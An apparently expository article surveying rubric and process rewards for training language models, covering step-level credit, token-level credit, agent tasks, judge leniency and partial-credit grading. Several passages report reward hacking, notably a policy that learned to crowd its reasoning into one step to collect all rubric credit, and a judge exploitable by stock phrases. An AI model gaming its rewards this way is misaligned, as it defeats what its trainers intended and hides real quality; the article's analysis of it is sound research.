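In mathematics, the obvious part of an answer to grade is a reasoning step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. In an early comparison on school mathematics, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but that correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The paper's best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of solutions with correct final answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

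Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When they used reward models to pick the best of many sampled solutions, the process model's choice was right on 78.2% of problems and the outcome model's on 72.4%. They used the scores only to select solutions, not to train a policy, which would have had far more opportunity to exploit errors in the scores.

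Human labels on that scale are expensive, so later teams estimated them automatically. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), a model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the step gets a good label if the continuations reach the right answer. This measures whether the model can reach the right answer from that step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct.

Suppose the model generates eight continuations from a step, and the step counts as correct if any of them succeeds. To use invented numbers, each continuation from a correct step on a hard problem might succeed 20% of the time. All eight then fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the correct step is labeled incorrect. After a wrong step, each continuation might still recover 10% of the time, so the wrong step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. More continuations reduce the first error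 but increase the second. Both errors depend on the problem and on what the model is good at, so they are partly systematic.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, confirmed this problem in practice. Reward models trained on such estimates generally performed and generalised worse than those trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. To address this, the team kept only the examples on which the estimate and the language-model judge agreed.

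DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. They also expected a learned step scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have complicated the process. They still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

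Most of the designs that followed in 2026 replace the trained step scorer with a prompted judge and written criteria. This avoids estimating labels from continuations, but it doesn't obviously solve the problems of defining steps and preventing reward hacking.

### Step-wise Rubric Rewards

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, first measured how often a whole-answer reward rewards wrong steps or penalizes right ones. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a language model check every step. In solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps were right in solutions with a wrong final answer.

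Their method keeps a rubric for each problem but ties every verdict to a step. One training problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric has three suggestions: multiply the equations, expand the product correctly, and isolate the answer. It also lists a pitfall, losing the 2 from the expansion, and a bonus for finding the answer without solving for x or y. The suggestions are worth 0.8 points in total, the pitfall subtracts 1 point, and the bonus adds 1.

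The policy writes its solution under numbered step headings. The judge reads the whole solution and returns, for each item, whether it applies and which step it concerns. The algorithm adds up the points for each step, then compares step 2 of one solution with step 2 of the other solutions to the same problem, and so on for the other steps. Every token in step k receives

advantage = outcome advantage + (points for step k − group mean for step k) / group standard deviation for step k

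The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage. It depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right, with a small part for correct format. The algorithm computes it separately, so a wrong rubric verdict cannot shift the group baseline, which is the average against which it compares final answers.

The noise still reaches the policy through the second term. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, so each correct one has an outcome advantage of +1. All eight multiply the equations in step 2, but the judge misses this in one of the correct solutions. If the other seven all receive the same points for step 2, that solution gets −2.65 from the second term, as a single misjudged answer did under ordinary GRPO. The total is −1.65, so training discourages a sound step in a correct solution.

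Xie and colleagues say that no solution can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. This seems too strong, since a solution that wins an undeserved point that the others lack gets a larger advantage on that step. The comparison also assumes that steps with the same number serve similar purposes. If one solution multiplies the equations in step 2 and another does so in step 3, the algorithm may reward or punish how the steps are arranged instead of the reasoning.

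The results are nevertheless good. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO, final answer only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric, scores per step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The last two rows use the same rubrics and the same judge, so the gain of about three points comes from how the algorithm uses the verdicts. The gain also appeared when the rubrics contained only suggestions, only pitfalls or only bonuses. It was much smaller in programming, between 0.2 and 1.5 points on four benchmarks, and DAPO without a rubric did better on one of them.

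Removing one part of the method at a time helps show where the gain comes from. When Xie and colleagues merged the outcome and rubric rewards into one number before assigning it to steps, the smaller model still reached 72.1%, so keeping noise out of the baseline seems to matter much less than assigning credit to steps. When they removed the comparison between same-numbered steps, accuracy fell to 56.8%. Rubric items that every solution satisfied then still earned points, and the policy learned to put all of its reasoning into a single step that collected all the credit. This reward hacking through the step boundaries confirms part of DeepSeek's concern.

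Step credit also reduced endless self-correction, from 48.1% of solutions with whole-answer rubric scores to 26.5% with step scores. Xie and colleagues also report that the share of solutions with both a right answer and entirely right steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but this is weak evidence because the samples are so small.

The method gives the judge another way to be wrong without making it more accurate. On 664 rubric items, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time about whether the item applied. When both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the judge matches the annotators on both only about 72% of the time.

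Repeating the judgement would probably not help much, because in a small test the judge gave the same verdict on an item 98.3% of the time. Most of its disagreements with people are therefore stable. Changing the judge made a moderate difference. Two alternatives gave 70.9% and 71.0%, with the slightly better result coming from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that judging every solution adds overhead but do not measure it. The method also depends on a strong model, GPT-5, to write the rubrics, and on a policy that divides its work into numbered steps.

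### Grad2Reward

A reward method can give credit to small parts of an answer without judging those parts separately. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one verdict per criterion on the whole answer, then works out which tokens influenced that verdict.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. When the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, the method calculates how sensitive the probability of that verdict is to each token's embedding (the gradient). Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a rough estimate of how much the token contributed to the verdict, compared with an embedding of all zeros. The method converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1 and divides the criterion's reward among the tokens accordingly.

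In the rubric for the warfarin question, the warning about bleeding is worth 5 of 12 points. If the words of the warning have 80% of the influence on the judge's verdict, they receive 80% of 5/12, or about 0.33, and the rest of the reply shares the remaining 0.08. The total is still 5/12. If the judge decides that the warning is missing, this criterion gives no reward to divide.

Grad2Reward therefore only redistributes credit. It can't correct a wrong verdict, and it may make a systematic error easier to exploit. If a judge credits any reply that contains "consult your doctor", those words probably influence its verdict most, so they would receive most of the reward. A policy might then learn to use the phrase sooner than it would from a single score. The shares are also always positive, so a false sentence in a reply that meets a criterion still gets a little credit.

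The way the method computes advantages from token rewards may also add noise. It credits each token with all the reward from its position to the end of the answer, then compares this sum with the average over all tokens in the group. If eight answers have the same total reward, spread evenly over their tokens, GRPO would give them all zero advantage. This method instead gives positive advantages to tokens near the beginning, which have almost the whole reward ahead of them, and negative advantages to tokens near the end. Because this effect depends only on position, it should in theory mostly average out over many samples, but it still makes individual updates noisier.

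Zhang and colleagues tested the method on medical and scientific questions, mostly with a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.5 after training, compared with 39.5 for GRPO on whole-answer scores and 40.7 for RuscaRL, which also uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.1, compared with 47.8 for GRPO and 48.6 for RuscaRL. The method beat GRPO on all four datasets and with a second test grader, though RuscaRL scored higher in a few comparisons. On two medical datasets, the method matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training steps.

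They also tried a cruder estimate of influence that used only the size of the gradient. Their table lists plain GRPO at 32.2 on HealthBench, but the main results give that score to the untrained model and 39.5 to the model trained with GRPO. The two cruder versions scored slightly below the trained model, at 38.7 and 38.0, and also did worse on one science dataset but better on the other two datasets. So spreading a reward over tokens doesn't reliably help by itself, and it matters how well the method chooses the tokens.

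Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one made surprisingly little difference, raising the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. Perhaps the small policy could not use the larger judge's more accurate verdicts, or the small judge was already good enough for these criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also compared Grad2Reward with three process reward models on mathematics, using an outcome reward model in place of the judge. Grad2Reward scored highest or tied for highest on five of six benchmarks. Its margins over the best process model were small. On one set of 500 problems the scores were 77.6% and 76.0%, and on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME the difference was one problem. The process models were trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, so this comparison does not show how Grad2Reward would compare with a process model trained on good human labels.

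The method needs no extra verdicts, but it requires a backward pass through the judge, a calculation also used in training, for the criteria that an answer meets. The saving in training steps therefore overstates the saving in computation. The backward pass also needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### DRACO and long agent tasks

Whole-answer scores are coarser still when a model works as an agent, calling software tools over dozens of turns. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents without checking whether the task succeeded. A judge model, GPT-5.4, writes criteria for each task after seeing six attempts at it, and the method drops any criterion that no attempt failed. The judge then scores each attempt once and cites the steps behind each verdict. An attempt's reward is the number of criteria it passes minus the number it fails,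 divided by the number that apply.

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per attempt, and DRACO divides that advantage among the steps. A step's quality Q is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality. In an attempt with a positive advantage, a step's weight is Q, and in one with a negative advantage it is 1 − Q. The advantage of each token in the step is then

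step advantage = attempt's advantage × (total tokens × step's weight) / (tokens in step × sum of weights)

For example, an attempt with an advantage of +1 has three steps of 100, 300 and 100 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights add up to 1.5. Each token in the first step gets 500 × 1 / (100 × 1.5), or 3.33. Each token in the middle step gets 0.56, and the last step gets nothing. Summed over all the tokens, this comes to 500, the same total as in ordinary GRPO. If the advantage were −1, each token in the last step would get −3.33 and the first step would get nothing.

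DRACO never reverses the sign of an attempt's advantage, so it doesn't penalize a bad step in a good attempt or reward a good step in a bad one. This is more cautious than the method of Xie and colleagues, in which the verdicts on a step can outweigh the outcome. But if the judge scores the whole attempt wrongly, DRACO keeps the total size of the error the same and concentrates it on fewer tokens.

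The main tests used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which programs check whether the agent completed its task. The researchers used these checks for evaluation and for one comparison run, but not to train DRACO.

| Training | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks | Challenge tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 31.7% |
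| Program's success check | 80.0% | 59.9% | 40.4% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 45.6% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Rubric for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% | 42.5% |
| Rubric for each task with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 43.9% |

Step credit added 3.2 points on normal tasks when each task had its own rubric, but only 0.8 with a fixed rubric. Gandhi and colleagues argue that general criteria give the judge too little that it can link to particular steps. The fixed rubric also soon stopped distinguishing between attempts, because the policy was passing about 95% of its criteria after about 25 training steps. On challenge tasks, adding step credit to the fixed rubric made results worse, and the fixed rubric without step credit was the most consistent version.

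The researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so a gap of one or two points may mean little. They also report that training on random rewards raised the score on normal tasks from 69.4% to 74.0%, so some of DRACO's gain over the untrained model may have little to do with the content of its criteria.

The judge cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. When the policy judged its own attempts, the cost fell to $316 and the score on normal tasks fell from 85.3% to 81.1%, still slightly above the score from training on the program's success check. The cheaper judge's errors leaned strongly toward false passes. In a test with a single call and no extended reasoning, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. In training, the team counted a criterion as passed only if the policy passed it in all three calls.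 Unlike dividing the advantage among steps, this rule reduces false passes, at least those that vary between calls.

Gandhi and colleagues did not check whether the credit goes to the right steps. They point out that a method can credit the wrong steps and still improve the policy, so a higher score on AppWorld doesn't show that the credit was correct.

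## Rubrics as Rewards: summing separate verdicts or scoring the whole answer

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score. Implicit aggregation is coarser, but it did better when they trained the same policy with each method.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

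Rubrics as Rewards used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. A language model (OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o) wrote a rubric for each question based on the question and its reference answer. The model was told to write 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a grader without expert knowledge to apply. It also labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics contained 7.5 criteria on average, close to the minimum.

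One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150. Explaining why the first dose is only partial counts for slightly less, and the pitfall is failing to mention the danger of overcorrection.

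The policy was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. For explicit aggregation, an essential criterion was worth 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.8. For implicit aggregation, the judge read the rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and the team rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

Rubrics as Rewards compared these rewards with Likert rewards, which are overall ratings on a short scale. In the simplest version, the judge rated the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, it could also see the reference answer. A further baseline added up verdicts on the same four generic criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was correct and concise.

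The medical test used 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Clinicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria, and a GPT-4 model judges answers against each one separately, so the benchmark itself uses explicit aggregation. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives these scores:

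| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Likert | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Likert with reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four generic criteria, explicit | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9% | 36.6% |

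Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics and on both tests. On HealthBench, it led by about 2 points with GPT-4o's rubrics and 5.5 with o3-mini's. This is surprising because explicit aggregation resembles the way HealthBench scores answers. On GPQA-Diamond, it led by 5 to 6 points, but the standard deviation over four runs of the test reached 5 points, and that does not include the variation between training runs.

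The version Gunjal and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 reports relative gains over Likert rewards of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 28% and 13% in the first version. These gains are percentages of the Likert score, so the 28% gain is a rise of 7 points, from 24.9% to 31.9%.

But the headline comparison is with a judge that never saw the reference answer, while the model that wrote the rubrics did. The Likert reward with the reference answer is a fairer baseline, and it scored 31.6% on HealthBench, almost exactly the same as implicit aggregation. Most of the gain over the plain Likert reward therefore seems to come from the information in the reference answer, and little from dividing it into criteria. This information also mattered in a separate experiment, where rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared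 with 32.4% for rubrics it wrote without them.

### Why explicit aggregation lost

Gunjal and colleagues plausibly suggest that the judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights can, but their other results do not clearly support this. In implicit training, rubrics without importance labels gave a HealthBench score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the complete rubrics. Either the judge could work out which criteria mattered, or their relative importance made little difference. Having enough criteria seems to have mattered more, since training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%.

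The wording of the pitfalls might also have hurt explicit aggregation. Under the published instructions for writing rubrics, each pitfall describes a mistake, such as "Does not mention...", and has a negative weight. If any pitfalls kept this wording in explicit training, the sum would have rewarded the mistake. A judge giving an overall score could tell from the rest of the rubric that failing to mention a danger is bad.

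One would expect separate verdicts to help weak judges most, because a yes-or-no question about one stated fact is easier than rating a whole answer. The experiment does not test this, since GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation. The team did vary the judge, but only to compare implicit aggregation with a plain Likert reward. The policies trained on medical questions scored as follows:

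| Judge | Implicit aggregation | Likert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most, by 4.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter judge hardly at all. With a rubric, the smallest judge produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges did. There is no obvious reason why it should, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

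Rubrics as Rewards also tested the judges without training a policy. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a worse version of each of 3,027 good answers to HealthBench prompts, for example by removing a safety warning or making specific advice vague. Judges with a rubric gave the good answer the higher rating more often than judges without one, and again the smallest judges gained most. This test probably favours rubrics, though. If a rubric's criteria come from the good answer, they will often cover the details that the worse version lacks.

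### Outcome, Likert and rubric rewards in one set-up

Explicit aggregation did better in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, which trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For the outcome reward, a program checked the final answer. For the Likert reward, a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policy's answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. For the rubric reward, the same judge checked each criterion in a separate call. Each problem had about five criteria, some for intermediate and final results and the others for the reasoning. An answer that met all the criteria about results received the full reward even if it failed the criteria about reasoning.

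The table shows average scores on twelve benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome | Likert | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 36.8% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 53.7% |

The rubric reward had the best average for both models, but the choice of reward made little difference. Every reward improved the larger model by at least 7.7 points, and the best and worst rewards were only 1.4 points apart. Of the three, the rubric reward scored highest on nine of the twelve benchmarks with the larger model, but on only five with the smaller one. These figures come from the best of ten checkpoints, or copies of the policy saved during training. Choosing the best one can hide that a reward made training unstable.

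The team concluded from the larger model's training curves that the outcome reward was sparse and the Likert reward was noisy. The average outcome reward was much lower than the others, and the team described training with the Likert reward as unstable. With the rubric reward, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose steadily and ended highest.

These curves are weak evidence for either explanation. An all-or-nothing reward will usually have a lower average than one with partial credit, whether or not it separates the answers in a group. A policy that solves every problem 30% of the time has an average reward of 0.3, but in only 6% of its groups of eight do all the answers get the same reward. If a policy instead always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, the average is still 0.3, but the answers in every group get the same reward. The team would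 have had to count these zero-variance groups to show that the outcome reward was sparse.

Checker errors may also have made the outcome reward less accurate. The checker was designed for mathematics, but two thirds of the problems came from other subjects, so it may have rejected correct answers it could not parse. If so, a low average would be partly due to wrong verdicts.

The Likert reward could produce a poor learning curve even if the judge's ratings were accurate. The team says it left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a judge that gave most answers a 7 or an 8 would have produced small updates. Rating the same answers several times would have shown how much of the spread in ratings was noise. On MMLU-Pro, the smaller model did best with the outcome reward, at 39.8%, compared with 38.4% for the rubric and 37.8% for the Likert reward.

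Most of the rubric's benefit came from the criteria about results. Training on these alone gave the larger model an average of 53.5%. Adding the criteria about reasoning, which made up 72% of the total, raised the average by only 0.2 points, possibly because they didn't affect the reward when all the results were right.

Unlike a single rating, separate verdicts also show which criteria an answer failed. In the full method, the policy writes seven answers to a problem. If none of them meets every criterion, the policy receives its best answer and a list of the criteria that answer failed, and writes a revised version as the eighth. This raised the larger model's average from 53.7% to 55.8%, a bigger improvement than came from replacing the outcome reward with the rubric reward.

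### Five rewards for logical reasoning

*Rubric as Reward* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, makes a similar comparison in formal logic. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under five reward conditions. The full rubric has five criteria. Programs can check whether the final answer is right, each step follows logically, and the format is correct. The other two, whether the answer uses the premises and whether the reasoning is complete, require judgement.

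The best condition rewarded the machine-checkable criteria in rubric form and reached 51.8% accuracy on 166 hard problems, 6.6 points above the baseline. The difference is 86 correct answers instead of 75, so chance could account for much of it. The paper reports that the same checks worked better as explicit criteria than as one composite reward. GRPO receives only one number per answer, so separating the checks can help only if it changes how they combine into that number. The benefit might therefore come from a better formula, which a designer could also use without a rubric.

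Policies with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning. Training improved performance on the criteria that a program could check but worsened it on the softer ones, which the paper calls an "optimization tax".

*Logic-Verified GRPO* (2026) compared a single verdict on the whole chain of reasoning with partial credit for each valid step, using the same model and sources of problems. Both rewards raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The main advantage of partial credit was better calibration, so a finer reward may improve a policy in ways that accuracy does not measure.

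### Why one overall score may still be preferable

A weighted sum treats the criteria as independent. Suppose a reply to the patient on warfarin warns her about bleeding, tells her to ask a pharmacist, suggests paracetamol and uses plain language, but then adds that a couple of ibuprofen tonight won't hurt. The reply meets all four criteria, so explicit aggregation gives it the maximum score of 1. A judge giving an overall score can lower it because the ibuprofen advice undermines the rest of the reply. The judge may also penalize a serious mistake that the rubric does not cover, although Gunjal and colleagues prompted it to rate answers by how well they satisfy the rubric.

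Implicit aggregation also needs fewer calls to the judge. With 16 answers per question and 7.5 criteria per rubric, explicit aggregation requires 120 calls for each question if the judge decides each criterion separately, while implicit aggregation requires 16. A team with a fixed budget could spend the difference on a stronger judge or more answers.

The disadvantage is that nobody can see how the judge arrived at its score. If a reply gets 7 out of 10, the designer does not know whether the judge missed the bleeding warning or gave it little weight. The judge also gives only one rating per answer, so random errors on separate criteria cannot cancel out as they can in a sum.

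### Rules judged alone and in a list

Giving the judge the whole list can also change how it applies each item. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. They asked six judge models whether the AI's replies in 500 conversations broke these rules, using both one rule per call and all 57 in a single call. They repeated every call five times.

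In one conversation, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and demands a simple answer without a lecture. The assistant gives a dose and says it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One of the 57 rules forbids regulated advice, including medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged this rule alone, but found no major violations when it judged all the rules together.

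Depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when they appeared in the full list, and it nearly always fell. Many of the largest changes were for style rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". But judges also became more lenient about some of the highest-ranked rules in the Model Spec, including one on preventing imminent harm.

The team then varied the length of the list. They counted a judge as inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differed from the most severe of its separate verdicts. For example, a judge that found a violation of any one rule on its own should also find a violation when given the whole list. With two rules, judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, they were inconsistent in 40% to 80%.

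Part of this increase could occur without any leniency. Suppose a reply breaks no rules, and a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time for each rule, whether it sees the rule alone or in a list. With two rules, the two procedures would disagree 4% of the time if their errors were independent. With 57, each procedure would report at least one false violation 44% of the time, and they would disagree 49% of the time. But random errors would make the full-list verdict stricter as often as more lenient, and Liao and colleagues found it almost always more lenient, so the leniency is real. Their rule-by-rule comparison uses the full list of 57, however, and the rise in inconsistency does not show by itself that judges become more lenient about each rule as the list grows.

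It is also unclear which verdicts are right, since the team had no correct answers to compare them with. In another of their examples, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the reply tells them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it judged only the rule against illicit behaviour, but decided that the reply encouraged safe behaviour when it judged the full list. Neither verdict is absurd, and an overall score is supposed to allow a judge to weigh one rule against another. But RubricEval, a 2026 test of rubric judges that Liao and colleagues cite, found that judges assessed criteria better in separate calls. Rubric judges already tend to credit criteria that an answer does not meet, so extra leniency would probably make them less accurate.

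Explicit aggregation has the same problem if a designer tries to save money by asking for all the separate verdicts in one call. Liao and colleagues tested this by requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. The overall verdict almost always agreed with the individual ones, but the individual verdicts were more lenient than those from separate calls.

This probably weakens the training signal. Suppose four of eight replies give a child's dose without advising the user to consult a doctor, and the other four avoid this mistake. If the judge overlooks the mistake when checking the full list of criteria, all eight replies get the same credit on that point, and the policy cannot learn to avoid it. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their judges, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their judges also answered a yes-or-no question about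 violations, and a judge that rates an answer from 1 to 10 against seven or eight criteria may behave differently.

Requiring a verdict on every rule, one of several remedies tried, made three judges more consistent and two less so. Telling the judges which rules took priority had similarly mixed results.

Training the judge worked better. They trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict on the full list matched the one implied by its earlier separate verdicts. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's full-list verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate ones, and made its reasoning about the full list longer. This method makes a judge more consistent, which improves accuracy only if its separate verdicts were better than its full-list verdicts to begin with.

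The remaining remedy is to rewrite the rules without changing the judge. In RuleForge, one model searches for conversations in which the rules are ambiguous, and another revises the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent. Both revisions added rules about priorities and exceptions, which the judge also received when it considered a rule separately.

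The same idea could help explicit aggregation handle interactions between criteria better. For example, the criterion about bleeding could require that the reply warns about the risk "and does not then say that a small dose is safe". A designer could also judge only the essential criteria in separate calls and use one overall rating for the rest. About 31% of the medical criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics are essential, so this would take roughly 53 calls per question instead of 120.

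## ResearchRubrics: pass or fail against partial credit

Rubric designers also have to choose how many grades a judge can give on each criterion. A middle grade allows partial credit, but the judge then has to apply two boundaries consistently instead of one. Researchers have mostly compared grading scales by how often judges agree with people or with each other, rather than by how well the resulting policies perform. The scale that produces the most agreement might not train the best policy.

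### Agreement with two grades and with three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It is a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, with 101 prompts such as requests for business plans or historical analyses. Human experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each prompt, 2,593 in all, with weights from −5 to 5. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. A judge grades each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and these grades count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

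Nine annotators graded 303 reports from three commercial agents, and the team compared their grades with those of three judge models. For the two-grade version, they counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They measured agreement with macro F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that grade that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' uses that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

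F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

Macro F1 was 0.717 to 0.760 with two grades and 0.527 to 0.567 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". The gap is large and appeared for every judge and every agent, but it overstates how much harder the middle grade made judging.

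One reason is that chance agreement is lower with three grades. Suppose a judge ignores the report and guesses, using each grade as often as the annotators do. Its precision and recall for each grade both equal that grade's share of the verdicts. The shares add up to 1, so macro F1 is 1/2 with two grades and 1/3 with three. A gap remains after allowing for chance. The judges' scores were 43% to 52% of the way from chance to perfect agreement with two grades, and 29% to 35% with three.

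The other reason is that the team merged grades after the judging, so verdicts that already matched still match, and some that differed now match too. The following invented counts for 100 criteria show how large this effect can be.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 7 |
| Annotators: partial | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Annotators: not satisfied | 5 | 5 | 20 |

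With three grades, the F1 values are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.65, which average 0.53. Merging "partial" and "not satisfied" gives 0.75 and 0.71, which average 0.73. Both averages are close to the published scores. The judge's verdicts on the reports are the same in both calculations, so the rise comes from dropping "partial", the grade on which the judge did badly, and from no longer counting ten disagreements between the two merged grades.

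Those partial verdicts can still be useful as rewards. In the invented example, the judge's grades correlate at 0.54 with the annotators' when partial counts as 0.5. If the judge's partial verdicts count as 0 while the annotators' grades stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.50. Macro F1 doesn't capture this difference because it counts giving half credit instead of full credit as an error equal to giving none. Other verdict counts with similar F1 scores could favour pass or fail grading, so it would help if studies published the whole table of verdicts.

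The claim about discriminative power is based on a comparison of the three agents. With three grades, Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. With two grades, they scored 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%, so the order stayed the same and the gaps grew slightly. But GRPO requires separating eight answers to one prompt from the same policy, which is much harder than ranking three products by their average over 101 prompts. A rubric with 26 weighted criteria rarely produces ties even with two grades, so partial credit should help more with short rubrics.

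It is also unclear how well the judges would have done if asked only for pass or fail. A judge without a middle option may well mark a half-finished answer "satisfied", since Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric judges often count a requirement as met when only part of it is. Asking for three grades and later merging them into pass or fail may therefore give stricter verdicts than asking for pass or fail directly.

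Wording affected agreement about as much as the number of grades did. Short examples in the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with two grades and by about 3 to 4 with three. But when a language model expanded each criterion into a sentence of about 100 words, agreement on two grades fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The annotators had presumably graded against the original wording, so part of this fall may come from judges correctly applying the changed criteria. Even so, a team that wants reliable verdicts should probably test its wording before it gives up partial credit.

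### Step-DeepResearch's strict mapping

The AI company StepFun did give up the middle grade when it trained its own research agent, a model with 32 billion parameters. As its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains, the team began with three grades worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong judge models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other grades. The team worried that this would make the reward unstable, so it converted the three grades into two before training:

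| Judge's grade | Criterion describes a merit | Criterion describes a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

A fault has a negative weight, so a 1 in the last column lowers the reward. The mapping therefore converts every partial verdict to the grade that gives the report the lower reward. A report that half explains a market's risks earns no credit for that criterion, and one that is partly off topic gets the full penalty. StepFun chose this mapping to avoid rewarding the policy for low-quality work or leaving small faults unpenalized. The two-grade version in *ResearchRubrics* instead counts a partial fault as no fault.

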